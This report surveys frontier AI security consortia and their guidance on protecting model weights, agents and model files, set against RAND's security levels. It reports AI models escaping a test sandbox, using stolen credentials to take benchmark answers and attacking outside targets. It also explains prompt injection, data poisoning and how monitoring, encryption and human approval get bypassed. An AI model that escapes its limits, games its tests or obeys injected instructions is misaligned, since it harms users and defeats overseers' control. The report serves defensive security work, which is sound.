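# Industry consortia and shared security practices for frontier AI developers

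## What needs protecting, and which industry bodies have taken it up?

Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have joined a series of consortia concerned with AI security. Member companies fund and largely steer these consortia, which write security guidance, build shared tools and help competing companies warn each other about attacks. The main three are the Frontier Model Forum, which four frontier developers founded in July 2023; the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which started a year later under the standards organisation OASIS; and the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker NVIDIA launched in July 2026. Membership in all three is voluntary, and no law requires anyone to follow what they publish. Whether this voluntary approach is enough depends largely on what the companies need to protect, and from whom.

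### What a thief gets

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model does its work well. RAND, an American policy research institute, supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing how to protect weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. A thief still needs suitable chips and some software, but avoids the main expense, which is the data, research and computing that went into training. This is why RAND describes the weights as a developer's "crown jewels".

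Copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft. Even if it does, it can do very little, because it has no connection to the thief's copy and so cannot switch it off, correct it or see what anyone asks of it. By contrast, a company can reset stolen passwords or send out a patch for a faulty program. The safeguards around a hosted model (account checks, monitoring, and filters that read the questions and answers) run on the developer's own servers and stay behind when the weights are stolen. The copy will still refuse certain requests as it was trained to, but further training can remove this behavior. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Gene Moody of the security company Action1, who said that once a model runs in isolation, its safety controls are one more layer of software, which a skilled person can modify,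 retrain or replace. Moody was talking about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but the same applies to stolen models.

The damage from a stolen model is limited because running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware, and because the model loses much of its value once better ones are on sale. Neither limit helps much against a state attacker (a government intelligence or military service, or a group working for one), which may want the model immediately for a few specific jobs.

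### Four threats that are easy to run together

The consortia's documents tend to group theft with several other problems under the heading of AI security. These problems differ in what the attacker gains, so they require different defenses.

Tampering with a model means changing it so that it misbehaves while its owner keeps using it, perhaps only in response to a particular trigger. An attacker might slip corrupted examples into the training data (data poisoning) or alter the weights or the code around them. These changes are hard to discover, but an owner who finds one can go back to a clean version if one exists. Encrypting the weights and limiting who can read them protect against theft but do little against poisoned data that the developer itself collected and used for training.

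A customer with an ordinary account can misuse a model without breaking into anything. They get it to help with something it should refuse, often by using a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get around the model's training. In a related attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads on another person's behalf. In both cases the model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can monitor the traffic, tighten the filters and close the account.

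Adversarial distillation means training a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission, in order to copy its abilities. It is hard to classify because it resembles both theft and misuse. The imitator sends the model questions and trains on the answers, which produces new weights that reproduce some of the original's abilities. The developer cannot recall these weights, just as it cannot recall stolen ones. Better security around the original weights would not prevent this, but the developer has a chance to detect the questions because they pass through its own interface.

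In the summer of 2026, frontier models also carried out attacks themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. They then used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Nobody stole or corrupted a model in either case, but the incidents still strongly influenced the agenda of the newest consortium, which focuses mostly on controlling what AI agents (models that take actions through software tools) can access.

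Each body groups these risks in its own way. CoSAI's charter (2024) lists "stealing the model" first among its examples of risks in scope, followed by poisoning, prompt injection and several attacks that extract private information from a model. CoSAI excludes misinformation, bias, phishing and malware generation, which it regards as content safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* sorts the information that members exchange into vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Its "threats" include both unauthorised access to a model and manipulation of it, so theft and part of what this report calls tampering fall under one label, while data poisoning counts as a "vulnerability" alongside jailbreaks. The categories alone therefore don't show how much of either body's work concerns theft.

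### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How hard model weights are to protect depends mostly on who is trying to steal them. RAND's report identifies 38 distinct attack vectors, from basic social engineering to military takeover. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the nine categories they fall into, including running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. The report also defines five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 opportunistic professional hackers, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop the standard operations of the leading state cyber services, and SL5 the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. For each level, the report recommends a preliminary set of measures that would "roughly" achieve it, in the words of *Securing AI Model Weights*,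 a summary by Irregular, the security company that Lahav runs. A level is therefore an informed judgement about which attackers a set of defences would probably defeat. It covers only theft of weights, so a developer could reach SL4 and still be highly vulnerable to distillation by any paying customer.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum; Amazon and Meta joined later. It has the legal form that American trade associations use but, according to its *Our mission* page, does not lobby. One of the five workstreams on its site deals with AI security. The others deal with biology, cyber capabilities, nuclear risks and developers' written policies for managing severe risks from their models.

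As of June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum admitted only applicants able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to its *Membership* page. Applicants had to acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks to public safety, publish their guidelines for dealing with those risks, and have review processes that could delay or suspend a release. They also had to support outside research and commit to at least three years of funding. None of the criteria covered how well applicants guarded their own weights. This is a curious gap for a body with a security mandate, since admission is the one point at which a voluntary body can easily impose requirements.

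The Forum's board has one representative from each member. Judging by their titles in the annual report, most work on policy or governance (OpenAI sent its head of national security policy, Microsoft its chief responsible AI officer), and none runs a security department. This suggests that the companies regard the Forum's decisions as policy decisions, though it may not affect the technical work, which the Forum does with experts from the member firms. The Forum's budget is also modest. Operating revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, and 61 per cent of spending went to programmes. That pays for staff who convene meetings and write reports, but it would not cover testing six of the world's best-resourced technology companies against a state attacker.

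### The Coalition for Secure AI

CoSAI resembles a standards committee more than a club. Its host is OASIS Open, which MeriTalk's *Tech Biggies Launch Secure by Design AI Coalition* describes as a Massachusetts non-profit consortium working on open standards and open source projects. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024) lists Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as founding premier sponsors, and Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Cohere and OpenAI among the other founders. Meta joined in February 2026, and OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) counted more than 40 partner organisations.

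Any developer can take part in CoSAI's technical work for free, while sponsors pay for a say in its decisions. CoSAI's *Join Us* page lists annual fees of $70,000 for premier sponsors and $2,600 to $31,500 for other companies, depending on their size. At that rate, the ten premier sponsors in February 2026 would together contribute $700,000 a year.

Contributors in one of CoSAI's four workstreams must agree on a document before it can become an official release. The Technical Steering Committee and the Governing Board then have five days to review it, after which the committee votes and the board holds a call for consensus lasting three to five days. Premier and founding sponsors may each name one committee member. CoSAI reserves at least two more seats for people from outside the sponsors, and no organisation may hold more than one voting seat. Drafts stay in public repositories throughout,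 so people outside the project can object, but their approval is not required.

Frontier developers help run CoSAI. In July 2026 it named co-chairs from Google and Cisco for its board, and from IBM and Anthropic for its steering committee. Anthropic, NVIDIA and Microsoft staff also sit on the board of OASIS itself, according to OASIS Open's *Board of Directors* page. They work alongside a payments company, an accounting firm and several security vendors, most of which use AI models or sell protection for them and have no frontier weights of their own to protect.

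### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Alliance is the largest of the three, and its membership is the hardest to establish. Press counts of its founding members on 27 July 2026 range from about two dozen to nearly 40. SiliconANGLE reported that the roster had passed 120 by 4 August, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* now calls all of the companies it lists inaugural partners. Such fast growth suggests that joining required little of a company, though a fair number of members contributed code.

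NVIDIA based its case for the Alliance on the Hugging Face break-in. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with openly published weights, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. NVIDIA concluded that defenders need capable models and tools that they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. The Alliance has also had a political position since its launch, when NVIDIA asked governments not to place blanket restrictions on open frontier models.

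That position matters for the protection of weights, because a developer that publishes its weights no longer has to guard them against theft, and an organisation built around open weights is an unlikely source of advice on keeping them secret. NVIDIA argued that closed weights do not prevent determined attackers from seeking or exploiting powerful AI. This is true of the most determined attackers, but it does not answer the case for keeping the others out. On RAND's scale, a developer at SL3 should be able to hold off criminal syndicates, which could simply download an open model. The Hugging Face episode is good evidence that open models help defenders, but it does not show how much they help attackers.

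The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company decided not to join the Alliance out of concern about people turning open-weight models into weapons. He also called for mandatory safety testing of all models. Google and OpenAI did not join either, and Muncaster, writing the day after the launch, could find no clear reason. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major frontier developers "need to be at the table". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security saw the Alliance as one of many attempts to set industry standards before governments legislate.

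On 2 September the Linux Foundation, the non-profit home of many open source projects, took over the Alliance's governance. According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), the move was meant to give competing companies neutral ground. It should ease the worry that one chipmaker would run the Alliance. The Foundation is neutral between vendors, but not on the question that divides the Alliance from Anthropic. On the day of the Alliance's launch, the Foundation had published the statement *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

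| | Frontier Model Forum | CoSAI | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | July 2023 | 18 July 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
| Host | None; a non-profit in its own right | OASIS Open | NVIDIA at first; the Linux Foundation since September 2026 |
| Members | Six in May 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | More than 40 partner organisations (February 2026) | More than 120 organisations (August 2026) |
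| Who decides | A board of member representatives, over an executive director | A Governing Board with one vote per organisation, and a Technical Steering Committee | The Linux Foundation provides the governance; the Alliance's site gives no voting rules |
| Funding | Member fees; revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year | Annual dues of $1,300 to $70,000 | No dues on the Alliance's site |
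| Stated purpose | Best practices, research and information sharing for frontier AI safety and security | Shared practices, tools and standards for building and running AI securely | Open models, tools and techniques for defending software and AI agents |

### Who belongs where

Amazon and Microsoft have joined all three bodies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Forum and have sponsored CoSAI, but they are not Alliance partners. NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere belong to CoSAI and the Alliance but not the Forum. The French developer Mistral and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, seem to have joined only the Alliance.

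SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum, the only one of the three bodies that consists entirely of frontier developers. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. That test is lenient in a fast-moving field, and SpaceXAI would probably pass it. The company plans to publish the weights of the Grok line, but until it does, it has valuable weights to protect.

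No Chinese model developer is among the Forum's members, CoSAI's founding and premier sponsors or the Alliance's inaugural partners. The absentees include Moonshot AI, whose near-frontier Kimi K3 model helped prompt the Alliance's creation. Any norms the three bodies agree on will therefore cover only American companies and some of their partners abroad.

### Guidance, de facto standards and binding standards

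Security norms differ in what happens to a company that ignores them. Guidance, such as the Forum's July 2024 brief on foundational security practices, is advice that a company can ignore without consequence. A de facto standard is a practice that customers, insurers or courts expect although no law names it. Corporate buyers of cloud software, for instance, routinely ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, an independent audit of its security controls. A binding standard is one that law or contract requires companies to meet, with penalties for failure. Payment card networks, for example, require shops that take cards to follow their data security standard.

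A document published as guidance can become a de facto standard two years later, with no change in its wording, if enough buyers start asking for it. CoSAI has the clearest path from guidance to standard. Its Governing Board can put a document through the OASIS standards process and later submit it to international bodies such as ISO. OASIS Open points out that governments refer to many of its standards when they buy technology, so text that began with a group of sponsors could become a condition of a government contract.

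The closest any of the three bodies has come to a binding instrument is the information-sharing agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. It covers what they tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but leaves each member to decide how to protect its own weights.

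## What has the Frontier Model Forum recommended for protecting weights?

Nearly all of the Frontier Model Forum's public advice on protecting weights is in one short issue brief, *Foundational Security Practices*, published on 31 July 2024. The Forum compiled it from material its members had already published and from discussions with their security experts, and presented it as a baseline account of how the companies approached security at the time. The brief is therefore part advice and part description, so it can't include much that the members weren't already doing.

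### The six groups of recommendations

The brief starts with general security principles, most of them familiar from other industries. Developers should use several layers of controls, so that no single failure gives an attacker access to the system (defence in depth). They should give each person and program only the access that the job requires (least privilege), require two or more administrators for critical tasks, and divide duties so that no one team controls a whole system. The Forum also recommends checking the identity of users and devices even inside the company's network, and splitting that network into zones with extra checks for entering sensitive ones (segmentation).

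One group of recommendations, on proactive testing, covers internal reviews, staged attacks by hired testers, timely patching and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). It also includes compromise assessments, which are searches of a company's systems for signs that an attacker is already inside. These assessments matter more for weights than for most assets because an attacker can steal a copy and leave the original in place.

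The Forum mentions weights by name only in its recommendations on deployment and distribution. There, it recommends encrypting them wherever they are stored, including in backups, and encrypting data as it moves between machines. It also recommends that developers write their security requirements into the licences of companies that distribute their models, and set clear rules for outside testers with access to model files.

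The Forum repeats its advice on least privilege and joint approval as protection against insiders. It also recommends keeping up-to-date records of who holds which permissions, using software that flags unusual behaviour, labelling sensitive data, and training staff to notice warning signs among colleagues. For incident response, it recommends plans to detect an attack, alert the right people and restore service. These plans help protect weights mainly if they interrupt a theft in progress.

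Finally, the Forum points to existing standards. Some are clearly relevant, such as the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Others, such as HIPAA, the American health records law, are much less relevant to protecting a model, and the Forum suggests borrowing from them only where they apply.

### How the main controls work, and which thefts get past them

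Least privilege gives access only to the people and programs that need the weights. An engineer who works on billing doesn't need them, so a thief who tricks that engineer out of a password still cannot open the files. This matters because such tricks usually work. RAND averaged the opinions of the experts it consulted and put the chance that social engineering would help a criminal syndicate towards the weights at more than 80 per cent, assuming an average technology company with basic defences. But it gave the same odds for the next step, turning a small foothold into wider permissions. Somebody always needs access, so a patient attacker goes after those people or the servers that run the model.

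Under joint approval, the system holds a request until a second administrator, using separate credentials, agrees to it. This stops a lone insider or an outsider with one stolen login. It fails if two insiders collude, if the second administrator approves without reviewing the request, or if someone can bypass the check. RAND warns specifically about bypasses, such as an emergency override or direct access to the underlying files. The Forum recommends joint approval for "security-critical tasks" but doesn't specify whether reading or copying the weights is one of them.

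With segmentation, an attacker who takes over an office laptop doesn't automatically have a path to the machines that hold the weights. They first have to cross a boundary that requires, for example, a physical security key. However, the software guarding that boundary can have flaws, and state attackers often know of flaws that the vendor doesn't. Some legitimate traffic also has to cross the boundary, because a model that serves customers must receive questions and send back answers. An attacker who controls the serving machines can try to hide stolen data in that traffic.

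Monitoring is the main defence against people with authorised access. Software records what each account does and raises an alarm when, for example, a researcher who normally reads a few megabytes a day starts copying whole model files. An alarm that someone reads the next morning comes too late, because a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. Colleagues can also notice warning signs, but not reliably. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of them.

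### What disk encryption does against three different thieves

Encryption is the most specific recommendation in the brief. The Forum suggests encrypting stored weights with AES-256, a standard method that scrambles a file using a 256-bit secret key. There are about 10^77 possible keys, and a thief who tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all, so guessing the key is not a practical way to break the encryption.

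Ordinary hardware cannot run a model while its weights are encrypted, because the chips answer a question by multiplying the unencrypted weights with numbers that represent the user's text. The serving machine therefore fetches the key, decrypts the file and loads the weights into memory, where they stay for as long as the model is in service. Encryption can protect the weights from a thief who copies the stored file without the key, but not from one who can read the serving machine's memory.

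If an outsider steals an encrypted backup, either by walking off with a drive or by copying a badly configured storage account, they cannot read it as long as the key was stored elsewhere. RAND's version of the recommendation calls for keeping keys in a dedicated management system, never in readable form, and making them available only to someone who has logged in.

Encryption does little to stop an insider who has permission to read the weights, because the system supplies the key when they open the file, as it would for any legitimate job. It still helps a little, because everyone has to get the key from a system that can log the request or require a second approval. But the protection comes from those rules, and if they let a researcher load the weights into a notebook for an experiment, that researcher can also copy them.

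A state attacker who controls the serving machines can read the weights from memory instead of the encrypted file, or request the key the way the serving software does. Encrypting the connection between machines, which the Forum also recommends, doesn't help either, because the data is decrypted when it arrives. The remaining defences are those that limit or detect outgoing data.

Confidential computing partly addresses this case. The weights are readable only inside a protected area of the hardware, which even the machine's administrator cannot inspect. The decryption key never leaves that area. Only code that reviewers have checked and signed can run there, and it outputs only the model's answers. RAND includes confidential computing among its measures for SL4. In mid-2024, it judged the technology not yet ready for production and noted that the versions for AI chips did not protect against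 someone with physical access. The Forum's brief doesn't mention confidential computing.

### What RAND recommends and the Forum leaves out

RAND's report was available before the Forum's brief came out, so comparing them is fair. A developer that followed the whole brief would have much of what RAND lists for SL2, including strong encryption, bug bounties and penetration tests, and some of what it lists for SL3, including joint approval and an insider threat programme. RAND designed SL2 to stop roughly one capable hacker with a few weeks and $10,000. It designed SL3 to stop about ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider with fewer resources but much better access. SL4 is for attackers equivalent to a hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and the help of a state. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 such operations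 a year.

The table sets the brief against RAND's measures for the two higher levels. SL4 includes everything in SL3.

| | Frontier Model Forum, 2024 brief | RAND, SL3 | RAND, SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Encryption, including backups | A few central locations; staff cannot make extra copies | Physically separate machines with a few defined connections |
| Number of people with access | As few as necessary; no figure | 100 with limited output, 50 on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies | No new figure |
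| How staff use the weights | No specific advice | Only through interfaces that make copying hard | Specialised hardware at every outside connection |
| Speed at which data can leave | No limit | A cap on some interfaces | A hardware cap on all connections, for example 5 per cent of the weights' size per year |
| Weights in use | No specific advice | No encryption in use | Confidential computing |
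| Testing | Penetration tests and red-teaming | An elite outside team with source code and employee credentials | Repeated attempts to steal the company's own weights |
| Layers of defence | Several | Two, each strong enough to hold alone | Four |
| Buildings | A mention in the introduction | Two locked or guarded entrances; regular searches for devices | No phones, laptops or USB sticks near the weights |

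The Forum's most important omission is probably a cap on outgoing data. Weights are much larger than most secrets, while a model's legitimate output is small. RAND gives the example of a server that accepts any code from researchers but returns only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a terabyte would take about 285 years instead of 13 minutes, which would give the monitoring that the Forum recommends time to detect the theft. A thief might need less time by taking a compressed copy or only part of the model, and RAND advises setting the limit with that in mind. Some of its experts doubted that such caps work or thought they would badly disrupt normal research.

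That disagreement may explain some of what the Forum left out. RAND's experts broadly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. A series meant to document "consensus approaches" would naturally include fewer measures from about that point on. But disagreement doesn't explain the omission of confidential computing, which had overwhelming support as a next step. It was one of eight measures that RAND called urgent in 2024, along with keeping all copies of the weights in a few controlled places and hardening the interfaces to them. The brief includes none of these three. It would be unreasonable to expect SL5 in a list of foundational practices, because RAND itself considered it out of reach at the time and thought that getting there would probably take help from the national security community.

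The brief also has no levels, thresholds or tests. It names encryption standards but gives almost no other settings, and it doesn't specify which attackers the recommended practices should stop. The Forum describes the practices as a starting point that "may not apply to all firms in all situations". RAND also warns against treating its levels as a standard, but a company can compare itself with RAND's list to find out which class of attacker it is probably unprepared for.

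### What followed the first brief

The Forum called the 2024 brief the first in a series and promised more detail, including on practices "unique to frontier model security". Three more briefs on security have followed. *AI for Cyber Defense* (November 2024) covers using AI to protect computer systems, and *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) covers a threat that bypasses the stored weights. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* appeared in June 2026.

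By September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. At least five of the briefs were about biological risks, and only one, from 2024, was mainly about preventing model theft. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Forum had proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, based on how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The rating resembles the scores that security teams already give to software flaws. The Forum can therefore produce a graded scale when its members want one, but it has not produced one for protecting weights.

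The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, still treats the 2024 brief as current. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, cites it to support the view that new AI capabilities don't demand new security practices. He lists layered defences, access controls, penetration testing and monitoring as the important measures. There is a good case for this view, since many thefts would begin with an ordinary stolen password or unpatched program, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that doing the basics well is important. But the 2024 brief itself stated that conventional practices must be combined with ones tailored to frontier AI. One such practice is the output cap, which depends on how large the weights are compared with what a model normally sends out.

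### The 2026 brief on AI agents

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* came out on 3 June 2026, the day before Meserole testified. It is longer and more technical than the 2024 brief, and it focuses on harm to the people and companies that use agents. The main attacks it covers are prompt injection, gradual corruption of an agent's stored memory, and compromised tools that feed the agent bad code or instructions.

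The Forum divides the defences into layers: the model, the guardrails around it, the software that manages its steps and memory (the harness), and the tools it can use. Its most useful distinction is between defences that usually work and ones that impose a fixed limit. Developers can train a model to resist instructions from strangers, or add a second model to detect attacks, but some attacks will get through. An agent with no outside connection cannot send data out, even if it tries to follow a malicious web page's instructions to do so. The Forum therefore advises against relying on detection alone. The attacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out during tests that summer both involved failures of this kind of limit.

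CaMeL, one design in the brief, turns the user's request into a small program and tracks the source of every piece of data as the program runs. This puts a fixed limit on the agent's instructions, so text in a stranger's email can supply information for the task but cannot add a new command.

The Forum also recommends caution with the "lethal trifecta", a phrase it borrows from other practitioners for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Its example is an email assistant that receives a message with hidden instructions to collect sensitive emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three conditions. Letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, access only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients would reduce the danger, but each limit also makes the assistant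 less useful.

Human approval is another safeguard, but the Forum acknowledges problems with it. People who have to approve too many steps start clicking through them, which can create an illusion of oversight. Nobody can review every action when many agents work in parallel. The brief leaves other questions open, such as how to grant permissions for one task and then withdraw them, how to monitor agents without invading users' privacy, and how to measure whether any of these defences work.

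The brief does not cover weight theft, but it does note that agents working inside an organisation could become insider threats. At a frontier developer, a coding agent that can read the stored weights, browse the web and open outside connections would have all three parts of the trifecta. The advice on limiting agents applies directly to this case, and a follow-up to the 2024 brief could usefully explain how.

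### The Forum's reasons for caution

The Frontier Model Forum warns on its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page that publications on AI and cyber threats can create "information hazards", meaning that they may help attackers, and commits to expert review of all such material before release. On its *AI Security Workstream* page, which covers the protection of models, the Forum promises to share information while managing the security risks of doing so. Members also have a private channel under the information-sharing agreement, so the public documents are not a complete record of what they tell each other.

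This is a good reason to keep a particular company's defences secret. An attacker would benefit from knowing where a developer keeps its keys, how much data an account can copy before an alarm goes off, or which files are decoys. It is a much weaker reason to withhold general recommendations. RAND's 2024 report already illustrates its attack vectors with hundreds of real examples and gives a long list of countermeasures. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the approach to the know-how behind AI systems and identifies 44 ways to steal it. A foreign intelligence service would learn very little from a Forum brief recommending a cap on outgoing data. It might learn more from an accurate account of which members already have such a cap, and so might customers and regulators. Because the Forum writes down what its members already do, it would be hard to write a more detailed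 sequel without revealing this. That may have discouraged one at least as much as the danger of teaching attackers new methods.

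## What have the Coalition for Secure AI and the Open Secure AI Alliance produced?

CoSAI and the Open Secure AI Alliance have published much more than the Frontier Model Forum, but very little of it is about keeping model weights secret. CoSAI writes papers and tools mainly for companies that build on models they didn't train. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which is only a few months old, has one draft set of rules for reporting incidents and a large collection of its members' software.

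### CoSAI's workstreams and publications

CoSAI describes its four workstreams on its GitHub page. One covers the supply chain, meaning the outside code, data, models and hardware that a company uses to build an AI system. Another helps security teams decide what to invest in as both attackers and defenders start using AI. A third is writing a catalogue of risks and controls, with a checklist and scorecard that companies can use to assess themselves. These three date from CoSAI's 2024 charter, which called for a survey paper from each by the end of that year. CoSAI later added a fourth, on secure designs for AI agents.

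More detailed guidance followed from September 2025. The table shows the items listed in the Coalition for Secure AI's (2026) review of its second year, plus the Risk Map, which Google donated in September 2025.

| Date | Output | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Risk Map | Risks to AI systems, the controls for each, and who should apply them |
| September 2025 | *Signing ML Artifacts* | How to prove that nobody has altered a model's files |
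| October 2025 | *AI Incident Response Framework* | How to detect, contain and recover from attacks on AI systems |
| January 2026 | *Model Context Protocol Security* | Connections between models and outside tools |
| March 2026 | *The Future of Agentic Security* | Companies' use of groups of agents |
| April 2026 | *Agentic Identity and Access Management* | How to identify agents and control what they can reach |
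| May 2026 | *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* | Who is responsible when an AI system fails |

Most of the 2026 papers are about agents. The Model Context Protocol is a common way to connect a model to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a customer database. The model reads the tools' descriptions and results as text, so a malicious tool can use that text for prompt injection. Identity is a problem because an agent often works with a person's login. The company then can't easily tell which of the two did something, or give the agent fewer permissions than the person has. CoSAI is already preparing a second version of the protocol guide.

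CoSAI also hosts Project CodeGuard, software that Cisco released. According to CoSAI's list of repositories, it builds secure practices into the work of AI coding agents and can be used with any model. NVIDIA also counts it among the tools that members have contributed to the Open Secure AI Alliance, so a combined total of the two groups' output would include it twice.

CoSAI's incident response framework adapts the sequence that NIST recommends for ordinary computer attacks, which starts with preparation. *Defending AI Systems*, CoSAI's summary of the framework, describes preparation as making an inventory of AI systems and setting up specialised response teams. CoSAI wrote separate guidance because an attacker can compromise an AI system without breaking into the machines it runs on. For example, a planted document that changes a chatbot's answers may not trigger the alarms a security team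 normally watches.

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) includes sample playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures for responding to particular attacks, such as training data poisoning and prompt injection. The playbooks use CACAO, a format for security procedures that software can read and partly carry out. The framework also has a chart showing who does each task and who is accountable for it.

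### How model signing works

CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* explains that an attacker can train an existing model further on poisoned data. The altered version may look the same to anyone who downloads it. As a defence, CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends model signing, in which the developer attaches a cryptographic signature to the files so that users can detect tampering and check who signed them.

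The method depends on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

Suppose that a toy model consists of three text files. The weights file contains only the word "hello", the configuration file "abc", and the tokenizer file, which in a real model tells the software how to split up text, "test". Signing and checking this model takes four steps:

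1. The developer calculates the hash of each file. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of the weights file is 64 characters long and starts with 2cf24dba.
2. The developer lists the three file names and their hashes in another file, called the manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. This produces a signature that only the holder of the private key could have made but that anyone can check with the matching public key.
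4. A user who downloads the model checks the signature on the manifest and confirms that it comes from the expected developer. The user's software then recalculates the hashes of the three files and compares them with the manifest.

Now suppose that someone changes the "h" in the weights file to a capital "H", which alters a single byte.

| File | Start of hash in the signed manifest | Start of hash after the change | Match? |
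|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 | No |
| Configuration | ba7816bf | ba7816bf | Yes |
| Tokenizer | 9f86d081 | 9f86d081 | Yes |

Verification fails because all the hashes have to match. If the attacker put the new hash in the manifest, the developer's signature would no longer match the manifest. If the attacker then signed the new manifest with a different key, the signature would be mathematically valid but from the wrong signer, so it would fool only users who had not decided in advance whom to trust. CoSAI therefore tells users to check the signer's identity against a written policy before they check the files.

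Model files are so large that the software hashes several at once or splits one file into portions. Model-sharing sites often offer the same model in several formats, and a manifest with a separate hash for each file lets users check only the files they need. CoSAI prefers to keep the signature in a separate file because the same method then works for every model format.

If a developer's private key leaks, whoever has it can sign malicious files in the developer's name. CoSAI therefore points to certificates that expire soon after signing, which the open-source project Sigstore issues. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still check a signature after its certificate expires.

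CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, the developer signs the finished model, as in the example above. At the second, each company that modifies a model adds its own signature, so users can trace the result back to the original. At the third, signed statements also cover details such as training data or test scores, and a company's software can automatically reject models that break its rules. A signature on such a statement proves who made it, but not that it is true. If a developer turns out to have lied about its training data, users can only stop trusting that developer.

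### What a signature cannot do

A signature protects a model only against changes made after signing. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code into a software update before SolarWinds signed it, so customers received a harmful update with a genuine signature. CoSAI mentions the attack as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak, but it better illustrates the risk of tampering before signing. The same could happen to a model if an insider altered the weights after training but before signing. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, and again on publication, to leave less time for this, though early signing doesn't help if the training data was already poisoned.

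Signing also doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights. A stolen copy of the toy model is identical to the original, so the hashes match and the signature is still valid. The signature could help the thief slightly by showing a buyer that the copy is genuine and complete. A thief who wanted to hide the model's origin could delete the signature file, and the model would run the same without it.

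CoSAI lists intellectual property protection among the benefits of signing models, and says that signing helps developers detect unauthorised distribution. Its example is much narrower. If a developer signs all its models, another company can't release a model and pretend that it came from that developer. But a thief would normally want to use the developer's model secretly or present it as their own.

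### Model theft in CoSAI's documents

CoSAI has consistently treated model theft as part of its job. Its charter lists model theft first among the example risks, and OASIS Open's press release for the 2024 launch also mentions it. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) includes it among the threats that conventional incident response isn't designed to handle. But none of the four workstreams is specifically about protecting model weights, and neither are any of the papers in the table above or the three that CoSAI has announced as coming next. Those three cover the integrity of model files, the Model Context Protocol and zero trust (checking every user and device even inside the company's network).

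The Risk Map contains the most specific treatment of theft. Coalition for Secure AI (2025) describes it as a common language for weaknesses that ordinary security practices often miss. The map defines seven roles, such as model provider and application developer, and links each risk to the people it affects and those responsible for the controls. A hospital's head of security, for example, can choose the role that fits and see the relevant risks. The map also comes as data files that security software can read.

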